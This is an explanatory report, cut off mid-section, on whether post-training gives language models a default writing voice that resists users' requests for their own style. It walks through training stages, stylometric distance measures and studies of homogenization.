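# Does post-training pull language models toward one default voice, even when users ask for another?

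## How a language model gets its voice, and the argument to be tested

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to continue many kinds of text. In post-training, developers train it to answer requests. Many users and some researchers suspect that post-training also gives the model a default voice that persists even when users ask for another.

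Suppose a user pastes in three of their own emails, all short, mostly in lower case and without a greeting. The user asks for a fourth in the same voice, telling a colleague that a draft will be late. The reply opens with "I hope this message finds you well", apologizes for any inconvenience and thanks the colleague for their understanding. It gets the facts right but sounds like an assistant instead of the user. One participant in the user study in *PersonaMail* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted email, complained about that exact opening line and always replaced it with a personal greeting.

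Post-training is an obvious possible explanation, but there are others. Three short emails may be too small a sample, and pretraining data also contains a lot of polite business correspondence. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what each stage of training does.

### From base model to instruct model

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining. It only predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. As Verma (2026) explains in *What Broke & Why*, a base model continues a prompt rather than answering it. If the prompt is a question about the capital of France, the continuation may be a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Lambert (2025) gives a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was",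 the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a calendar note about 2009.

So a base model tends to take its voice from the text it is continuing. Given the three emails, it might well produce a fourth in the same voice, but it might equally produce the colleague's reply or the footer of a web page. The user has no dependable way to choose among these, since an instruction is only more text to continue. Post-training makes such a request possible, and any complaint about its side effects has to be weighed against that benefit.

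A model that has gone through post-training is called an instruct model. Its chat template is the fixed markup that labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and marks where the assistant's next message begins. The system prompt is a message at the start of the conversation containing standing instructions, such as Lambert's example of always replying in the style of a pirate. Zero-shot prompting means giving the model a request without examples, while few-shot prompting means putting several examples before the request, as the user with the three emails did.

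Instruction tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, but examples in a prompt do not. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, makes the same distinction. The email case therefore sets habits stored in the weights against a page of examples that lasts for one conversation.

### What each stage rewards

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of each successive token in the answer. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the data differ, and developers commonly exclude the request from the calculation so that the model learns to write answers rather than requests. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate the example answers, including their greetings and turns of phrase.

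So it matters who wrote the demonstrations. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000, most of them written by people. Newer recipes use far more, and other models write most of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent recipe in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and every intermediate version of the model. The SFT set for its instruct model covers about 2.15 million prompts. The team replaced answers from older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with new ones from GPT-4.1. A model trained on these answers may well pick up GPT-4.1's style along with its facts.

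The next stage, preference optimization, uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers to the same request. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Both methods rely on judgments of whole responses, and both teach the model what to avoid as well as what to produce.

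Lambert describes this stage as largely about style, which makes it the first place to look for the origin of a default voice. Verma divides the work a little differently, with SFT teaching form and preference tuning teaching taste. These are practitioners' rules of thumb, and a greeting could count as either form or taste. The distinction matters less than whose taste the models learn. Lambert notes that they learn the average preference of many raters, and *Large Language Models* lists unrepresentative raters and almost entirely English data among the limits of the InstructGPT work. A rater can judge whether an email is clear or kind, but can't judge whether it sounds like the sender unless the prompt includes samples of the sender's writing.

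Often no human rates the answers. For many of the Olmo 3 pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer comes from a version of Qwen3 about a fiftieth of the size. For others, a GPT model did the judging. Both methods favor longer answers, so Ettinger and colleagues capped the length difference within pairs at 100 tokens for chat data. Length is easy to notice and count, but other traits of the larger model's prose can enter the training signal the same way, without anyone choosing them.

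The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, and a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the reference, code passes its tests, or a response to an instruction meets explicit constraints. These checks don't measure voice, so a correct mathematical answer gets the same reward whatever voice the model writes it in.

In practice, the final stage seldom rewards only correct answers, though its name suggests that it does. About 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning set for Olmo 3's instruct model are general chat. For these, another language model scores each response between 0 and 1 for quality, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a wider practice of rubric rewards, in which an AI judge marks a response against a list of criteria, and mentions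 style among the things developers may want to reward. The kind of writing the judge scores highly can therefore shape the model's voice even at this stage.

Three further facts complicate comparisons of models before and after post-training. First, developers shape a model's manner on purpose as well as by accident. Lambert calls this character training, and much of it consists of controlling the language in the training data, for example by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". Second, base models now also train on assistant prose. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, put instruction data into the later part of base training to prepare the model for post-training. Third, post-training recipes differ. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and then using them as teachers for a single final model, while others were not, so a finding about one recipe may not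 apply to another.

### Style and content

The user's message about the late draft might read like this:

> draft's not going to make it today, sorry. thursday. the numbers in section 2 were wrong and i'd rather fix them than explain them

Or like this:

> Hi Sam, I hope you're doing well. I wanted to let you know that the draft will be ready on Thursday rather than today, as I need to correct some figures in Section 2. I apologize for the delay and appreciate your patience.

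Both versions have nearly the same content: a delay, a new date, a reason and an apology. Style is how a message conveys that content, including its capitals, sentence length, greeting and warmth. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a study of workplace emails, rated messages for formality and empathy, and the second version would probably score higher on both. A writer's voice is the part of their style that recurs across texts, whatever the subject.

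Style and content overlap. The remark about fixing the numbers rather than explaining them is a small joke that also shows Sam something about the writer's priorities, so cutting it changes the style and loses a little content. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one supportive. The supportive reply is warmer, but it also includes advice that the blunt one lacks, which is to pick one or two points for the audience to remember. A researcher who compares the style of two texts has to make sure that a difference in content isn't mistaken for a difference in style.

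### The argument in five premises

A model's default voice is the style it writes in when the prompt doesn't specify one. The target voice is the style the user asks for.

1. Models have a recognizable default voice.
2. Post-training created that voice, or sharpened it.
3. Post-training made models respond less to information about style in the prompt.
4. When a user asks for a particular person's voice, the output stays nearer to the model's default voice than to that person's.
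5. This defeats what the user wanted.

Each premise in the list needs its own evidence, because each can be true while the next is false. When people notice that assistant prose all sounds alike and conclude that the assistant cannot write like them, they skip the premises in between.

A recognizable voice might come from pretraining. If the prompt gives no hint of a style, a model may fall back on the most common register in similar documents, and office email was bland long before chatbots existed. Only comparing the same model before and after post-training can separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for fiction, using four versions of one model: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The paper also states the strong form of the premise, that post-training "installs a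 fixed writing regime".

Even if post-training creates a default voice, that voice may be only a starting point, like a word processor's default font, which does little harm because users can easily change it. The importance of the default depends on how much the output changes when the prompt gives a reason for it to change. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this in-context steerability, and one of their examples is a user who wants an email in their own style. They distinguish it from the more familiar use of examples, which is to bring out a skill the model already has. Two sample French translations show that the task is translation, and the model can do it because it learned French in training, but three emails from a stranger contain information the model could not have had before.

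Sorensen and colleagues describe steerability in terms of Bayesian reasoning, where evidence shifts a set of starting odds. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work against the user. Suppose the starting odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the default voice over the user's, and each email the user pastes in is five times as probable under the user's voice as under the default. If the emails count as independent evidence, three of them shift the odds by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, which leaves the default voice ahead by 8 to 1. With starting odds of 50 to 1, the same three emails would put the user's voice ahead by 2.5 to 1. In this example, the model uses the emails fully in both cases, and the default stays ahead in the first only because training made its starting odds so high. Experiments are needed to determine whether post-training really has this effect.

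An instruct model could respond less to the prompt than its base model does and still produce text closer to the user's voice than to its own. An output may also be close to the default without a weaker response, because the samples were few or because the user writes differently to friends and to colleagues. A model could also do well with one kind of information about style and badly with another. A user can describe a style ("short, dry, no greeting") or supply samples of it, and traces of a style can enter the prompt without the user asking the model to follow them. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) tested whether a model's drafts picked up participants' styles from their notes, which gave planned details in forms such as bullet points.

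The last premise concerns the user, and measurements of text cannot establish it alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a study that asked participants separately whether an essay was in their own voice and whether they were satisfied with it. The two answers can differ. The user with the late draft may have wanted to sound like themselves, or may have just wanted to finish the email, in which case the assistant's version was good enough. If the fourth email had been a letter of condolence to an old friend, the same stock phrases would have been a failure.

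## How the distance between two writing styles is measured

To check whether an assistant's email is closer to its default voice than to the user's, we need a way to measure how far apart two styles are. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style by countable features, offers several. Researchers developed most of them to find out who wrote a disputed text.

Researchers identify authorship in two ways. In authorship attribution, they choose the most probable author of a text from several candidates. In authorship verification, they decide whether the same person wrote two texts. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey updated in September 2026, recommends verification when only some of the possible authors are known. Attribution always selects one of the candidates, unless the researcher allows "none of these" as an answer. If it assigns an email that a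 language model wrote to the user rather than to 49 strangers, the email's style is closer to the user's than to the strangers', but it may still sound nothing like the user. With verification, the researcher can conclude that the email doesn't match the user's writing.

### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows introduced Delta, a measure of the distance between writing styles, in 2002. It uses the most frequent words in a set of texts, usually the top 50 to 500. Most are function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which depend little on a text's subject and which writers choose without much thought.

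For each word, the researcher takes its rate in a text, subtracts its average rate across all the texts in the study, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate usually varies between texts. The result is a z-score. A z-score of +1 means that the word is one standard deviation more common in this text than on average. Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts, Q and A, over m words:

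Δ(Q, A) = (1/m) × Σ |zᵢ(Q) − zᵢ(A)|

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author. Here is an example with three words and two candidates, using invented rates per 1,000 words:

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 50 | 55 | 52 |
| and | 30 | 5 | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

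The z-scores are −1, +1 and +1.5 for the disputed text, −0.5, +0.4 and +1 for Author A, and −0.8, +0.8 and −1 for Author B. A differs from the disputed text by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so Delta, the average difference, is 0.53. B differs by 0.2, 0.2 and 2.5, so Delta is 0.97, and A is the more likely author. The raw differences would favor B, because B is closer on two of the three words and its differences add up to 8, compared with 9 for A. Delta favors A because the use of "but" normally varies so little that B's gap of five per 1,000 words is large.

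Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, point out that the averages cancel when one z-score is subtracted from another. Each word therefore contributes its difference in rate divided by its standard deviation, so a researcher can see how much each word adds to the distance. In the example, "but" contributes 2.5 of B's total of 2.9. Pronin and Kazartsev also tested Cosine Delta, a variant that compares the directions of the two lists of z-scores instead of adding up the gaps. It reliably grouped novels by author in English, French and German.

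Studies need to compare the frequencies of far more than three words, because one author's habits vary. Counts in *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (Savoy, 2026) work out to about 8 uses of "I" per 1,000 words in Charles Dickens's *Oliver Twist* and about 15 in his *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. Judged on that word alone, the two novels would appear to have different authors. The frequency of "I" depends heavily on the narrator and the amount of dialogue, which is one reason to leave pronouns out, as *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) does.

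Delta also has no fixed scale. In Savoy's tests, the distance between the Gospels of Luke and Matthew rose from 0.442 when 50 words were compared to 0.597 when 800 were. A single value therefore can't show that two texts are close, though Delta can still rank candidates. Savoy also considers attribution unreliable when texts are well below 5,000 words long, so three short emails are too little text.

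### Biber's dimensions

Delta can show that two texts differ, but a list of function words gives little idea of the differences a reader would notice. The linguist Douglas Biber's multidimensional analysis, set out in the 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing*, describes those differences better. Biber counted 67 features in several hundred spoken and written English texts. Most of the features were grammatical, such as past-tense verbs, contractions, passives and several kinds of subordinate clause.

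Many of these features vary together. Texts with many contractions, for example, tend to have many first-person pronouns and present-tense verbs, and fewer nouns and long words. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, to reduce the 67 features to six dimensions. He named each dimension after what its features seemed to do. The first runs from "involved" language, such as a phone call, to "informational" language, such as an official report. The others concern narrative, dependence on the immediate situation, persuasion, abstraction, and the elaboration of information in real time, as in an unscripted speech. To place a new text on a dimension, a researcher converts its feature counts to z-scores, adds those for the features at one end, and subtracts those for the features at the other.

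The resulting scores are easy to interpret, but they don't always match a reader's impression. The polite email about the late draft uses "I" four times and "you" or "your" three times, while the terse one uses "I" once and never addresses Sam directly. The polite email is therefore more involved as measured by pronouns, though most readers would probably call it stiffer.

Biber's dimensions are better at describing registers, the kinds of language people use in particular situations, than at identifying individuals. *STEB*, a benchmark for measures of style (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), tested NeuroBiber, a program that estimates 96 features like Biber's. NeuroBiber scored 9 out of 100 at finding other texts by the same author, while simple counts of function words and phrases scored 43. Biber's approach is therefore more useful for describing a default voice than for checking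 whether a model has matched a particular person's style.

### Distance to one author's habits

Delta treats every word as separate evidence. If two features nearly always move together, it counts the same habit twice. It also ignores combinations, which can be more revealing than either feature alone. Mahalanobis distance deals with both problems. It compares a text with a statistical model of one author's writing:

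D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of feature values in the new text, and μ is the list of the author's average values for the same features. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies across the author's texts and how each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives deviations more weight in directions where the author's texts vary less.

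In an invented example, an author's use of contractions and use of first-person pronouns have a correlation of 0.8. In one new text, both features are two standard deviations above the author's average. In another, contractions are two above and pronouns two below. The straight-line distance from the author's average is 2.8 for both texts, but the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first and 6.3 for the second. The first text could be the same author writing more casually, but the second combines frequent contractions with infrequent first-person pronouns, which the author almost never does.

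Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, used this distance to study 400 writers of news, emails, blogs and forum posts. Their features covered vocabulary, syntax and psychological categories of words. Before testing any language model, they checked the method on new texts by the same people. The nearest style model belonged to the right author for 69% of the news articles and 82% of the blog posts. That is good for a choice among 50 or 100 people, but the method still made many errors.

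Such a model needs many samples. With three emails, the covariance matrix has no inverse once there are more than two features. A researcher could estimate the matrix from other writers' text, but that assumes this user's habits vary in the same way as theirs.

### Authorship embeddings

In all these methods, a person chooses the features. With an authorship embedding, a neural network learns them instead. The network turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and developers train it to give texts by the same author vectors that are close together.

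The training is contrastive. *Whodunit?* (2022) describes how developers use positive pairs, two texts by one author, and negative pairs, two texts by different authors. They adjust the network's weights to reduce a penalty that falls as the vectors of a positive pair move together and those of a negative pair move apart. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, and a writer's favorite topic, such as fishing, can help to tell authors apart just as comma habits do. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) therefore warns that nothing guarantees that the network learns only style.

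Research on language models often uses one of three embeddings, which differ mainly in their training pairs. LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) treats any two texts by one person as a positive pair. One common version was trained on more than 300 million Reddit comments by a million users, according to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). LUAR can also combine several texts by one person into a single vector. Anna Wegmann's style embedding, also called CISR, uses positive pairs in which the two texts are on different topics, so the model can't match them by subject. StyleDistance uses synthetic examples designed to separate style from topic.

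Researchers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors pointing the same way have a similarity of 1. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

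### What counts as close

A similarity score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing how pairs of human texts score. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) compared pairs of human texts using Amazon reviews of about 700 words each by 2,144 people. They paired two reviews by each person, formed an equal number of pairs by different people, and measured the cosine distance within every pair. They repeated this ten times with new random pairs for six embedding models.

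With the version of LUAR that performed best, same-author pairs were 0.197 apart on average and different-author pairs 0.371. The threshold that best separated them was 0.265, so closer pairs were counted as the same author's work. With Wegmann's embedding, the threshold was 0.121. Two reviews at a distance of 0.2 would count as one person's work with LUAR but not with Wegmann's embedding. The threshold depends on the embedding, the kind of text and the rule used to choose it. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, for example, sets the threshold at the median distance among all its training pairs.

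Researchers use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to judge an instrument without choosing a threshold. AUC is the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a random different-author pair, with ties counting as half. Suppose two same-author pairs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two different-author pairs score 0.7 and 0.3. The same-author pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the Amazon reviews, LUAR reached 0.961 and Wegmann's embedding reached 0.876.

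A threshold gives only a yes or no answer, so a study needs two reference points to measure how close an imitation comes. The human ceiling is the average similarity of two texts by the same person, and the human floor is the average similarity of two texts by different people. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, calculated both for 50 bloggers, using LUAR and combining five posts at a time. The ceiling was 0.756 and the floor 0.626. Since the ceiling is well below 1, an imitation that scored 0.75 would be about as similar to a blogger's writing as the blogger's own posts are to each other. Sawant's language model scored about 0.5 however the prompt asked for the blogger's style, which is almost as far below the floor as the ceiling is above it.

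The reference points also show when a measure is too weak to be useful. When Sawant compared rates of 60 function words instead, the ceiling was 0.742 and the floor 0.695, so the measure hardly distinguished one blogger from another. The model's posts scored between 0.741 and 0.761, close to or above the ceiling, even when the prompt contained no information about the blogger's style. Without the floor, those scores would look like perfect imitation. Sawant suggests that the model uses function words in roughly average proportions, which makes its posts score as similar to any blogger's.

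Reference points need to come from the same kind of writing as the texts being tested. Gupta and Ishihara's average distance between reviews by the same author corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.80, which is higher than the ceiling for blogs. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* sensibly compared embeddings on its own participants' unassisted writing before choosing LUAR, which was the best at telling those participants apart.

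### Comparing whole collections

Some claims about default voices concern collections of texts rather than pairs. A model might produce stories that are each plausible but resemble one another far more than human stories do. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two collections, X and Y, using the similarities within and between them:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

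The function k, called a kernel, gives a value near 1 for vectors that are close together and near 0 for vectors that are far apart. The first term averages k over pairs within X, the second over pairs within Y, and the third over pairs with one text from each. If the average similarity is 0.4 between two human stories, 0.8 between two of a model's stories, and 0.3 between a human story and a model's story, MMD² is 0.4 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. If both collections come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, so the result is about zero.

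MMD can detect differences in the spread of styles that a comparison of averages would miss. Suppose half of the human stories are terse and half are ornate, while all of the model's stories fall midway between. The two averages are the same, but with a suitable kernel the MMD is above zero.

Li and colleagues applied MMD to StyleDistance vectors in their study of fiction. A high value can mean that the model's stories have moved away from the human ones or become more uniform, so the researchers also measured the variance across stories. Neither number measures whether a continuation suits its story, because both would stay the same if someone shuffled the model's continuations among the stories.

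### Topic that passes for style

The oldest problem in the field is that people write about different subjects, so a measure of style can pick up topic instead. Wang's survey reports that a character-based classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% when researchers swapped the subject areas of the training and test texts. In another study, a model that used only content words reached an AUC of 0.95 on a benchmark supposedly free of topic clues. Function words are less affected by topic, but in a collection of Greek newspaper articles by two authors, four of ten frequent function words still varied significantly with it.

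Topic can make a language model look like a skilled imitator of style. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a summary of a news article and asked it to write the article, without showing it any of the journalist's work. Their attribution models still placed the right journalist among the top five of 50 candidates 84% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Adding five writing samples raised the figure only to 87%. The journalists covered different beats, so the summary alone was often enough to identify them. For blogs, adding samples raised the figure from 17% to 39%. A score for imitation therefore needs a baseline in which the model receives the content but no samples.

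The wording of a prompt can distort a measurement of style. When Sawant used the first sentence of a blogger's post as the prompt instead of a neutral summary, the share of comparisons in which an AI judge decided that both texts had the same author rose from 22% to 50%, even though the prompt gave no other information about style. The sentence contained some of the blogger's vocabulary and punctuation.

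STEB tests directly for confusion between topic and style. Rivera Soto and colleagues compared 40 models on 96 datasets. In the simplest version of one task, the model has to match a reference text with another in the same style, while a decoy shares the topic but not the style. Another task is to find an author's other texts in a large pool. The scores below are out of 100, and the overall score averages these tasks with several others:

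| Measure | Finding an author's other texts | Matching style despite a decoy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (Reddit Million User version) | 75.7 | 20.8 | 50.7 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 44.0 | 49.3 |
| Wegmann's embedding | 45.9 | 33.8 | 45.6 |
| Function-word counts | 43.1 | 14.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (trained on meaning) | 35.2 | 23.1 | 34.7 |

LUAR is by far the best of these at finding an author, probably in part because it is poor at ignoring topic. StyleDistance does better against the decoy, but it was trained on some of the datasets used to test this. Without those datasets, its lead over Wegmann's embedding shrinks to about two points. The benchmark's creators were partly testing their own work, since Rivera Soto led the development of LUAR and Wegmann led that of her own embedding. Another version of LUAR came first overall, with 50.8, but by less than a tenth of a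 point. StyleDistance came first on the benchmark's second overall score, which penalizes reliance on topic more heavily.

The hardest verification pairs in STEB share no subject matter. LUAR's AUC fell from 0.87 on the easiest pairs to 0.61 on these. Wegmann's embedding did best on the hardest pairs, but its AUC of 0.66 is still closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect score (1.0). Prompting a large language model instead is not clearly better. In a small retrieval test, a version of LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

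Register causes a similar difficulty. Wang describes an argument by the linguist Jack Grieve, who accepts that stylometry can tell authors apart but disputes what it detects. Grieve compared two columnists of similar background at the same newspaper and found that they differed mainly because each wrote in a slightly different register. On this view, a person's measured style largely reflects the register they choose for a situation. If the user's three samples were notes to close colleagues, a formal letter by the same user might be far from them in measured style, and a model that wrote the letter exactly as the user would have written it would get a poor score.

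### Short texts

In *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) measured how much text the instruments need. Their benchmark contains 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. They tested 47 neural models, including general-purpose embeddings and language models whose internal vectors they extracted. They did not test LUAR, StyleDistance or Wegmann's embedding.

The verification results are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the model mistakes different authors for the same one as often as it mistakes one author for two. The lowest rate was 10.4% for texts of up to ten tokens and 4.8% for texts of more than 500. Retrieval improved more with length. The base model Llama 3.1 8B placed another text by the right author in its top five for 13.5% of the shortest texts and 54.3% of the longest. Several short texts can make up for the lack of a long one. In Sawant's blog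 data, LUAR's AUC rose from 0.76 with one post to 0.96 with five, so the measurement should work better for a user with many old emails than for one with three.

A model can do well on AuthBench's verification task and still do poorly at search, because each search covers 21,808 documents. The best verifier, the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUC of 0.968 but placed a correct text in the top five for only 24.7% of searches. At its equal error rate of 7.6%, about 1,650 wrong documents per search would pass as the same author's work. The verification score is also inflated because Huang and colleagues count every document by someone else as a negative example, so many of the pairs the model has to tell apart aren't even in the same language.

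Results also differed greatly by genre, with a best top-five rate of 84% for research papers and 9% for media reviews. Huang and colleagues attribute such gaps to more regular writing habits in some genres, but topic is at least as likely a cause, since researchers tend to keep writing about the same things. The best model on research papers, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, was trained to match meaning and did poorly on STEB.

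In AuthBench, the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B were almost equally good at recognizing authors, with top-five rates of 25.3% and 24.7% and AUCs of 0.967 and 0.968. Post-training had left nearly all the information about authorship in the model's internal vectors. Recognizing a voice is easier than writing in it, so the instruct model may still be worse than its base model at imitating authors. If it is, this result suggests that the cause isn't a loss of information about how authors differ.

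### Copied text and machine text

All of these measures fail when text is copied, because a copied sentence has the style of the person who wrote it. Savoy's study of the Gospels shows this with Delta. Luke and Matthew share many passages almost word for word, and whenever Matthew was among the candidates, it came out nearest to Luke. Once Savoy removed Matthew and Mark, the nearest book was Acts, which most scholars believe Luke's author also wrote. Gupta and Ishihara found the same problem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had the smallest distance of any model in their study but had reused whole sentences from the samples. They detected the copying by comparing the model's overlap with the samples to the overlap normally found between human texts. People repeat themselves too, so a test for copying should allow some repetition.

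LUAR was trained on human writing, so its distances reflect how people's writing differs. A language model's writing may differ from all human writing in some further way. If so, part of every distance between a generated text and a human one would exist only because a machine wrote one of them, and the human floor would be too strict a standard for a model.

Sawant rejects this objection, mainly because LUAR could still distinguish generated posts by the blogger they were meant to imitate. Given two pairs of generated posts, one with the same target and one with different targets, it scored the same-target pair as more similar 92% of the time. If LUAR detected only that a machine had written the posts, it would score them all as alike. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the prompts summarized each blogger's own posts, so generated posts with the same target may also have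 shared topics. LUAR could also detect both the target's style and a constant machine component. Sawant's own figures are consistent with that, since generated posts had an average similarity of 0.858 to one another even when they imitated different bloggers, but only 0.522 to real posts.

STEB gives some independent evidence that these embeddings respond to machine authorship. On machine text altered to evade detectors, LUAR scored 75 out of 100 and STAR, another authorship embedding, scored 100, though both did much worse on ordinary machine text. A score below the human floor therefore shows that generated text is far from the target, but not how much of the gap comes from failing to imitate that particular person. It is safer to compare outputs from the same model with and without the user's samples in the prompt, because any machine component the two outputs share largely cancels, leaving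 the change that the samples made.

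## What counts as a default voice and as a pull toward it

To tell whether the user's fourth email sounds like the assistant, a researcher first has to establish what the assistant sounds like. There are two reasonable ways to do that, and they can give different answers.

### Two definitions of a default voice

The simpler way to identify a model's default voice is to ask many times for an email about a late draft, without describing a style or giving samples, and take the typical style of the replies as the default. The alternative is to request many styles, such as curt, chatty, legalistic and flowery, and see whether the replies converge on one style. If the requested styles differ widely but the replies are similar, the model has a style it tends toward, which may or may not match how it writes when the prompt doesn't mention style.

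A model might write stiff, polite emails by default but switch to the same breezy register whenever someone asks for a casual voice, whether a teenager's, a tired manager's or the user's own: "Hey Sam! Quick heads-up, the draft's landing Thursday!" A user who pasted in three of their own terse emails would get this voice too. It would sound nothing like them, but a test that measured only distance from the stiff default would count it as a success.

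Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, provide evidence of gathering. They simulated a social network of AI agents, each running on one of five open models. Every agent had a persona, consisting of a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts, and the personas rotated among the models. A classifier using only words and character sequences identified the model behind a post 92% of the time (20% by chance) and the persona 33% of the time (2.3% by chance).

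They then averaged the posts for each combination of model and persona. In 92% of cases, the average most similar to a given one came from the same model playing a different persona. With 43 personas and five models, each average has 42 others from the same model and only four with the same persona. A same-model match is therefore more likely by chance, but it would happen only about 20% of the time. A bigger problem is that the personas came from Moltbook, a platform whose users are AI agents, so the target voices may have been much alike to begin with. Some of the phrases that identified a model, such as Magistral's "ah user", also look more like stray remarks about the task than like a voice.

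In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that a model's default can lie far from the middle of what it does on request. They measured activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes, rather than the text. They had three instruct models play up to 275 characters and compared the average activations for each character with those for ordinary replies. On the main dimension along which the characters differed, the default lay at the edge of the range, near roles such as evaluator and consultant and far from bards and ghosts. On the next nine dimensions, it lay well inside the range.

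The middle of that range depends on the list of characters. A list of office workers would have put the middle closer to the default than the list with ghosts and leviathans did. So the point where replies gather is informative only if the researcher also knows where the requested styles lie. More detailed requests don't necessarily spread the replies out. In tests of judgments and opinions rather than prose, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that richer persona descriptions made the personas less distinct from one another.

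### Four kinds of homogenization

Homogenization, or reduced variation among texts, is a different matter from having a default voice. Researchers use the word for at least four comparisons:

| Variation across | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|
| Samples | One model's repeated replies to the same prompt |
| Prompts | One model's replies to different prompts |
| Users | Texts that different people write with the same model |
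| Companies' models | Different models' replies to the same prompt |

A model can be uniform in one of these ways and not in another. If an assistant matched every user's voice but gave each user the same email whenever they repeated a request, its writing would vary little across samples but a lot across users.

Variation across samples is the easiest to measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to one request was above 0.8, measured by an embedding that mainly reflects meaning. Someone who asks for a single email never sees this repetition. People are more likely to notice habits that recur across pieces of writing. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that characters named Elara dominated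 stories by Qwen and Gemma models. In the same study, the most common four-word opening began up to 22% of one model's stories, but under 5% of a typical model's.

An early experiment on variation across users also compared a base model with one trained on human feedback. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers, who produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base GPT-3 model and one with suggestions from InstructGPT. Padmakumar and He summarized each essay as a list of key points and calculated its average word overlap with the other essays on its topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than those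 written alone.

With either model, the writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions and the model wrote roughly a third of the text, so heavier use of InstructGPT doesn't explain the result. The parts that people wrote themselves were no more alike than before, so the uniformity came from InstructGPT's contributions.

This was an important early sign that post-training might reduce variety, but the increase over writing alone was only about 8%, and it was more in the points people made than in their voices. Nobody had asked InstructGPT to imitate the writers. The two models were also commercial products rather than successive stages of one documented training process, so something other than feedback training may have contributed.

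### What models from different companies share

If every company's model had the same default voice, users couldn't escape it by switching assistants. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) looked for a shared character in nine models from nine developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A system prompt named two of 144 traits, such as "poetic" and "structured", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The base model GLM 4.5 Air then judged which trait the reply showed. After 10,256 trials per model, Krishna and colleagues ranked the traits using Elo, the system that rates chess players by their wins and losses.

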